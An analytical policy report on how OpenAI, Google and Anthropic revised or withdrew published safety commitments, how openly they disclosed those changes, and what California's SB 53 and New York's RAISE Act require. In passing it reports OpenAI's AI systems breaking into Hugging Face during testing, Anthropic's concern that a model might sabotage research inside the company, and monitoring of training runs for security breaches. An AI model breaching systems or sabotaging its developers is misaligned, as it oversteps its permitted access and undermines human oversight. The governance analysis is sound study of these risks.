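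The promise of disclosure has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI didn't say when it would acknowledge an adjustment, so it could do so on the day it released the less protected model. Second, when SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, its evidence includes "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. OpenAI didn't commit to acknowledging that judgement publicly, so SAG could conceivably accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without anyone invoking the clause.

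### What the list of changes left out

OpenAI announced the removal of persuasion and disclosed its substance, but gave no advance notice. The new framework and the blog post have the same date, and OpenAI set no later date for the change to take effect. The critics in Fortune's coverage the next day were responding to a finished document.

The 2023 version of the framework required staff who wanted to amend it to send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the proposed text, with evidence for and against the change. OpenAI's leadership then decided, and the board could overrule them. If OpenAI followed this procedure, someone there wrote down the evidence against dropping persuasion, but outsiders haven't seen it.

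The list of twelve changes discloses the clause about rivals, the removal of persuasion and a decision to "deprioritize safety drills", which OpenAI had planned to hold at least once a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, nonetheless accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn reported that his complaint was about fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples. A model fine-tuned on laboratory protocols may be more useful to someone building a weapon than the original, so testing only the original can underestimate the danger. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI instead promised to test with the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely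 refuses. It mentioned fine-tuning in these tests only as an example of what to do if it released the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone retrain the model.

The relevant entry in the list describes this as "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". Someone who read only that would think the testing had become more thorough, and wouldn't learn that OpenAI had narrowed a promise. Adler was right, and by the definition used here this was a silent edit. Stein-Perlman claimed that OpenAI had been ignoring the promise anyway. If so, its testing may not have changed much, but critics lost a written commitment they could have held the company to.

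The second change missing from the twelve entries concerns audits. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its test results and safeguards, though OpenAI would decide how often. In version 2, it promised outside testing only if it judged that a release warranted it and testers were available. Stein-Perlman again accused OpenAI of ignoring the earlier promise, and called the new wording weaker but more honest.

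OpenAI also didn't disclose a change to its biological and chemical thresholds, and described the framework's levels in its announcement as "clarified". Under the 2023 version, a model was rated Critical if it gave "anyone" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI couldn't develop it further until safeguards had reduced the risk. In version 2, OpenAI removed that criterion from the Critical level, so the same model would now normally count as High, and OpenAI wouldn't have to stop developing it.

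One unlisted change made the framework stricter. The Critical level in cybersecurity used to require a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Now the model only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", a lower threshold that triggers the strictest rules sooner. The omissions therefore don't all favour OpenAI, and some may result from careless drafting. But anyone who wanted to know which promises had changed had to compare the two documents themselves, because the list summarised the changes instead of marking each one.

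### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 legal document

Part of what OpenAI removed now appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance framework it published in May 2026. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

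OpenAI set three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It called its approach "exploratory" and wrote that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. It took much the same position in April 2025. OpenAI now has to explain how it deals with manipulation, but no level of persuasive ability triggers a particular safeguard or prevents a release.

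Manipulation is probably in the document because of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy both that code and California's frontier AI law, and didn't attribute the category to either. The European code is the likelier source because OpenAI associates it with "systemic" risks and the Californian law with "catastrophic" risks, and election interference fits the first description better. An earlier draft of the code also dealt with the subject. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn noted that some members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft at the time made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. A change of mind at OpenAI is an unlikely explanation, since the company still argued against testing for manipulation before release, and OpenAI's announcement (2026) described the Preparedness Framework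 as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

If the code is the reason, a legal requirement restored the category without restoring the old limit on release.

### The 2026 rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. During testing in July, OpenAI's AI systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and covers training as well as release.

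Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's own post promises, more vaguely, to "evolve" it. The 2023 date is a little misleading, since OpenAI had replaced the tracked risks, the levels and the release rule in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for reviewing amendments, so the rewrite didn't formally depend on the preparedness team, but that team knew the old rules best.

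In its August post, OpenAI gave notice that a change was coming and said it intended to involve external organisations. But it did not publish the proposed text or a date, or give the public a way to comment, so outsiders had nothing specific to object to.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. The first Critical model, Astra, came before that update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, designated it as Critical under the existing framework, and the company released it two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The description of Astra's abilities closely follows the cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI had lowered in 2025, including the reference to "many well-protected systems". Under the older wording, which referred to all software, OpenAI might have had more room to argue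 that Astra wasn't Critical.

Version 2 also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, the company paused a significant number of Astra projects but continued those that met its strictest security rules. Whether this complied with version 2 depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. OpenAI described its new protections in blog posts, and version 2 does not require it to put them in the framework itself.

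For models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

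In late September, OpenAI extended these ideas to training as a whole. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of each advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

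As of late November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework, published a draft of one or opened a comment process, so its newer and stricter rules are scattered across blog posts. The framework has a version number, a list of changes and an internal procedure for amendments, however imperfect, but OpenAI hasn't committed to any of these for the rules in its posts. It could relax the monitoring requirement without editing the framework.

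## Which commitments have Anthropic and Google withdrawn, and how openly?

Google and Anthropic have also withdrawn promises about their own conduct. They made four such changes between February 2025 and February 2026, and disclosed some much more fully than others.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google didn't renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights.

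Google's AI principles had a section titled "Applications we will not pursue", which listed four entries: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate principles of international law (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). The section was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025. Google removed it on February 4.

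Google's old pledge on surveillance covered only technology used for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). It did not rule out surveillance that respected those norms, although SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) described it as covering surveillance technologies in general.

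The new principles have a section on "responsible development and deployment", in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The old principles required Google's staff to reject any proposal for an AI weapon, however carefully its designers planned to supervise it, whereas the new ones allow staff to approve it if they consider the oversight adequate.

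Bloomberg spotted the change first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. Bloomberg's article, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), relied on screenshots of the old page. When the reporters asked Google about the change, a spokesperson sent a blog post that the company had published the same day.

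In the post, Google described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. It called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security", The Verge reported. But the post didn't mention the promises Google had dropped, according to AFP's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (Daily Sabah, 2025).

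EPIC wrote that Google "announced" an overhaul, while SiliconANGLE wrote that Google had acted "quietly". Both descriptions are fair, because Google announced new principles without mentioning the removal. The removal was therefore a silent edit, much like OpenAI's a year earlier, when the changelog entry was about "clearer" usage policies.

Google's stated wish to support national security could explain why it would reconsider military work, but not why it no longer rules out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. EPIC objected that the new language was vague enough to allow both weapons and surveillance.

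### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed to voluntary commitments proposed by the Biden administration. According to People of Color in Tech, the commitments included internal and external security tests before release and investment in cybersecurity. Anthropic listed its commitments on its transparency hub, a part of its website about its safety practices.

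Shortly before March 6, 2025, Anthropic made the deletions that the Midas Project noticed. It kept other commitments on reducing AI-generated sexual abuse images, as OODA Loop reported, so the page had not just gone offline. Anthropic appears not to have published a comparison of the old and new wording or a reason for the deletions. It explained itself only after the Midas Project drew attention to them, when Jack Clark denied that the substance had changed and promised a fix.

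By July 23, 2026, Anthropic's hub had an overview of how the company was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The overview is arranged by area of focus instead of by agreement, because the company found that its commitments overlapped a good deal. This may make it easier to read, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the deleted 2023 pledges came back, or when.

Even if Clark was right, the deletion matters to critics, who need the original wording to argue that a company has broken its word. It is less serious than Google's change, though, because Google never claimed that its old pledge still applied.

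### The security standard for Claude Opus 4

The third change concerned who Anthropic's security has to keep out. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy used a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included the ASL-3 Security Standard, meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights.

Before May 14, 2025, the standard for protecting the weights from theft explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. That day, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy, which amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic then no longer had to protect the weights from a skilled employee acting alone, or from a less skilled employee working for a state.

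Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. It had therefore made the standard easier to meet just before the standard first applied.

Anthropic announced the new version on its policy page and described the wider exclusion, but called it "a minor revision". It gave its reasons in the changelog, which it still prints at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 was mainly a response to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger arises when many users can use a model without safeguards, and that theft is less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, which is a way of wording prompts that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. Anthropic added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they didn't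 significantly affect the risk.

The standard also applied to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic argued that the main danger with these models was sabotage by the model itself inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because having few potential thieves doesn't limit the harm. One employee could give the whole world an unguarded model by publishing the weights online. Anthropic also couldn't recall published weights, whereas it can block a jailbreak after discovering it. It would have to argue that insiders are very unlikely to steal and publish a model, which it doesn't do in the changelog entry.

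Anthropic has since taken the threat from insiders more seriously, at least for more capable models. In version 3.4, it recommends that companies whose models dramatically speed up research guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it on its own.

### The commitment to pause

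The fourth change removed the promise Anthropic's policy was best known for. In the original policy of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

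Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safety requirements are in the second group, and Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 3.4 contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

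| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
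| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic and a rival with poor safeguards are both months from a highly capable model. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all safe. Under version 2.2, it normally had to hold back until its own safeguards were adequate, but it warned that it might lower that requirement if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first promise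 requires.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

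Anthropic had also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's admission that only some of this had happened. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company alone stopped training models.

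Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the changes, defended them in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

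Karnofsky is right that the policy was always revisable. But Anthropic called it "a public commitment" in the first sentence of version 2.2, so readers weren't careless to get the wrong impression. They also had reason to rely on the policy's promises until Anthropic changed them.

Zvi Mowshowitz's main criticism, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, though he gave it credit for saying so openly. In a second post, he wrote that people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. Because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, he thought relying on it required trusting the company, and he advised readers to treat it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also agreed with Peter Wildeford, another commentator, that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed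 if the company doesn't meet the standards it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, was more favourable. GovAI thought the new version made Anthropic more transparent, but noted that the company still reports on itself and that rivals might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Critics can also point to the timing. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The company therefore loosened its rules when it was close to having to do more under them. However, although it was not required to, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included much of the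 analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

The rewrite also came out on the day the Pentagon gave Anthropic its deadline to accept "all lawful uses", but the deadline probably didn't cause the rewrite. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal that the company had already set under the new policy on February 19.

### What replaced the commitment

Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safety, and Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them publicly. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the risks of Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify those risks. Anthropic must disclose in these reports when it considers a model risky in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

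In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal in the Roadmap to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological questions as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic reported that it had finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal is more specific than a promise to keep risk acceptable, and easier to check, but missing it wouldn't have obliged Anthropic to delay a model.

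Anthropic also has to get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion, which can embarrass the company but can't stop a release.

Many of these duties depend on the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has rewritten its definition twice. In version 3.1, issued on April 2, it clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, issued on July 8, it specified that progress at a constant or slowing overall pace doesn't cross the threshold, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without speeding up. The second change loosens the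 policy by making the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic listed it first among the changes and explained it.

Some of the other revisions were stricter. Version 3.2, issued on April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Version 3.3, issued on May 26, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose where it had redacted a Risk Report, but allowed it to limit the completely unredacted version to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

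Within months, Anthropic stated in a November 10 securities filing that it had met the redefined threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone following the safety policy might have missed the decision.

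Outsiders can't easily check that decision. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluation group METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The November decision rests on forecasts, some of which Anthropic hasn't published.

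On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

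The delay supports Anthropic's claim, added in version 3.1, that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. It also shows how the policy change works in practice, because Amodei chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the same essay, he proposed that governments block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That is close to the rule Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

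### How Anthropic amends the policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust can't veto changes. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog. It therefore doesn't have to give advance notice, and it doesn't have to invite comments.

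Anthropic seems to have followed the public part of this procedure, with some gaps. It published versions 2.2 and 3.0 with effective dates and changelog entries, but the entry for version 3.0 only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post for a summary. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but none for version 3.0, the most important change, though a redline of a complete rewrite would be messy.

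Anthropic's changelog can also be more complete than the notices on its policy page. On the page, Anthropic described version 2.1, issued in March 2025, as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of required safeguards. In the changelog, it disclosed that it had also dropped an older commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. For version 3.1, it said on the page that neither of the two main updates significantly changed the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

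Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic followed the internal steps, because neither the policy page nor the changelog records a board vote or the Trust's opinion on any version. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance with its main procedures about once a year, and the reviewer could check whether it followed these steps.

Anthropic disclosed the insider exclusion and the end of the pause commitment, so neither was a silent edit, but it was less direct about the pause. The Indian Express identified three main changes in the announcement: the separation of company plans from industry recommendations, the Roadmap and the outside reviews. Readers had to infer that the first change ended the commitment to pause, although Anthropic confirmed this to Business Insider. The table applies the same three questions as before to all four cases. Removing the White House pledges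 counts as a silent edit only if Anthropic dropped the commitments as well as the text.

| Change | Announced? | In advance? | Substance disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, February 4, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| White House commitments on Anthropic's website, by March 6, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders, May 14, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, but called "minor" |
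| Anthropic's commitment to pause, February 24, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, but not as a headline change |

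## What notice do companies give now, and what does the law require?

Google and Anthropic gave no advance notice when they withdrew promises in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic does give its customers advance notice of changes to its usage policy. It announced a new version on October 8, 2026, to take effect 35 days later, on November 12, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes.

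### Anthropic's notices to customers

Anthropic had announced at least two earlier versions of its usage policy about a month ahead. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) gave customers 27 days' notice, and *Usage policy update* (2025) gave them 31. All three updates tightened some rules and loosened others.

| Announced | Main rules tightened or spelled out | Main rules loosened |
|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2024 | Extra safety measures for high-risk uses such as healthcare decisions; bans on inferring race or religion from biometric data and on finding content for governments to censor | Organisations may build products for minors on Claude; police in more countries may use it for tasks such as summarising documents |
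| August 15, 2025 | A new section on hacking and malware; named types of weapon | No general ban on lobbying and campaign content; high-risk safeguards apply only to consumer-facing uses |
| October 8, 2026 | Weapons software and arming drones; tracking people through previously collected data; human control of dangerous hardware; sustained cruelty to Claude | No general ban on personalised voter and campaign targeting |

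Anthropic has a practical reason to warn customers of policy changes. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of a contract. Businesses that build on Claude may also have to change their products or their own contracts, which takes engineers and lawyers time. Marks & Clerk noted that a company with a customer-facing chatbot could be exposed to its users' behaviour, and advised such companies to check whether their own terms cover conduct that breaks Anthropic's rules.

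Anthropic has loosened its rules on politics in two steps. In 2024, it barred customers from using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations. In 2025, it allowed political writing but kept its ban on voter targeting, saying that users had found the broader ban an obstacle to policy research and civic education. In 2026, it dropped the general ban on targeting too, so that non-profits, for example, could produce voter information in different languages.

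That example doesn't justify the whole change, since Anthropic could have made an exception for translation. Business Today reported that deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data remain prohibited. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restricts building profiles of people from several sources without their knowledge only if the profile serves a use prohibited elsewhere in the policy. So a campaign could probably use Claude to write each voter a different, honest message based on a profile the voter has never seen. The policy's ban on monitoring people's online activities might still prevent some of this. These voters may not be Anthropic's customers, so a notice to customers may never reach them.

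### How much the notices disclosed

Anthropic's 2025 announcement summarised "some of the changes" and linked to the full new policy a month before it applied. The Verge noted in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* that the summary left out the weapons rules. The old policy already banned using Claude to produce weapons, explosives and other systems designed to cause harm. The new one also named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site. This change only made an existing ban more specific, so customers who missed it lost no protection.

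Anthropic was less forthright about its high-risk rules, which require safeguards such as human review when customers use Claude for legal, financial or employment matters. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it was "clarifying" that these rules applied to consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses. The 2024 announcement hadn't mentioned this limit, so the change looks like a loosening. Anthropic seems to have partly reversed it in 2026. The current policy lists the decisions it covers, including screening job applicants and setting loan terms, whether or not a consumer sees Claude's output. A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicant or borrower must be told that AI helped produce it.

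Readers can check Anthropic's descriptions by comparing the texts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) is still on the company's website, marked as replaced and with a link to the version before it. Automated summaries are less reliable. In its machine-written account of the 2026 update, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* states that the policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", but Anthropic had already prohibited that for years.

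Advance notice gives outsiders a chance to object, but there is no sign that Anthropic changed the 2026 text before November 12. The copy ConductAtlas captured on October 21 already had the November date, and by late November the policy on Anthropic's website contained all the main changes announced in October. But Marks & Clerk wrote on November 4 that customers who connect Claude to hardware must comply with Anthropic's "Model Hardware Standard". The policy's section on physical actions doesn't mention that standard and sets out the controls itself. This is weak evidence of an edit, because the law firm may have meant a separate document.

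In its 2024 and 2025 announcements, Anthropic presented the new rules as settled and didn't ask for comments on the text. It gave customers a month to prepare.

Anthropic's notices also cover only the default rules. The current policy allows Anthropic to agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. The Pentagon's terms, which already differed from the commercial ones, could therefore change without public notice.

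### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, by contrast, published a new version of its behaviour document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, ten weeks after the previous one, and invited comments on the finished text, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It adds guidance on using a person's context and memory and on supporting human oversight, and it omits most of the earlier detailed guidance on style.

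The Model Spec ranks its principles by who can override them. Root-level principles come only from OpenAI, and users can't override them. User-level principles apply unless the user explicitly says otherwise. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. A model asked to free up space on a server, for instance, might delete files that a colleague still needs. Users now have more formal authority to tell the model to disregard such side effects.

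OpenAI disclosed this move in its changelog. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and regretted the change, though he cited an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it had no practical effect, given what users could already do. He also found that OpenAI had removed most of two user-level sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and had described this as deleting style guidance. He objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Readers of that description alone would not have guessed that such a section was affected. But Mowshowitz found the absolute limits unchanged and the two versions similar overall, so the description probably left out little of practical importance.

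The lack of advance notice also matters less for this document than for a usage policy. According to CNA, OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, so critics may be able to object to a principle before OpenAI trains a model to follow it. They can't tell how long they have, though, because OpenAI doesn't publish a training timetable.

OpenAI has sometimes asked the public for views before making changes. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. The company compared their answers with the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. It also published the data. OpenAI chose the questions, and nobody could respond to the proposed wording as they could if a draft were put out for comment. The survey did lead to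 changes, however, while Anthropic's month-long notices are not known to have done so.

Routine updates get less publicity. When OpenAI put the source text of the Model Spec on the code-sharing site GitHub, it said it would no longer write a blog post for every update and directed readers to the Model Spec website. Readers can follow every version there, but only after OpenAI has published it.

### Do companies warn only the people they bind?

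These cases suggest that companies give advance notice of changes to rules that bind their users, but seldom of changes to rules that bind the companies themselves. Most of the changes covered so far fit this pattern.

| Change | Whom the rules bind | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Customers | 27, 31 and 35 days |
| OpenAI's usage policy, October 2025 | Customers | At least 26 days |
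| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | Customers | None found |
| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | Google | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 and February 2026 | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | OpenAI | None |

Companies gave advance notice of four of the five changes to their rules for customers, but none of the five changes to their rules for themselves. The sample is small, and it is uneven because the changes to companies' own rules are mostly ones that critics noticed and disliked. A full count might include some that companies announced in advance. OpenAI's August 2026 statement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework comes closest to advance notice, but it included no draft text or date.

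The pattern makes commercial sense. A customer who breaks a new rule can lose access, so a company that enforces one without warning will annoy its paying customers. But when a company weakens a promise about its own conduct, customers don't have to rewrite any software. The people who relied on the promise, such as researchers, legislators and the public, usually have no contract that entitles them to notice.

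OpenAI's removal of its military ban is the exception, and it suggests that companies give notice when customers need to prepare for a change. Lifting the ban required nothing of customers, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to warn them. Anthropic did give notice when it lifted restrictions, but always in the same announcement as new ones that customers had to prepare for, so it's unclear whether it would give a month's notice of an update that only loosened its rules.

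### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If they make a material change to the framework the law requires, they must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

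SB 53's deadline for publishing a material change to a company's framework comes after the change is made. Suppose a company decides on June 1 that it no longer needs an outside laboratory to test its safeguards. It could release a model under the weaker rule on June 2 and publish the new framework, with its reasons, at the end of the month. The law prohibits the company from keeping the change secret indefinitely, but it doesn't give anyone the chance to object first.

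Companies give notice to the public, usually on their websites. The law doesn't require them to publish a marked-up copy showing what changed, so readers may still have to find the changes themselves. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher considers this too little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion when she wrote. The threat of a lawsuit may still matter somewhat, because it would bring bad publicity and force the company to defend its conduct in court.

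New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53, so companies there will probably also be able to change a framework first and explain the change afterwards.

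Neither state stops a company from weakening its framework, as long as the framework still meets the law's general requirements. Gallagher lists this as one of three gaps in the law, along with weak minimum standards and the lack of independent checks on compliance. She also cites Dean Ball, a policy commentator, who has argued that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices. His argument is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute but a weaker reason to let companies delay notice, since a legislature can require a company to publish changes in advance without deciding what the framework should say.

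Congress could also override both laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### Which document the law covers

SB 53's notice rule applies to the framework a company publishes under the statute, which may not be the document with the company's most detailed promises. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that the document "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. It keeps a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

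The legal document is broader in one respect, because its threshold for severe risk is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk.

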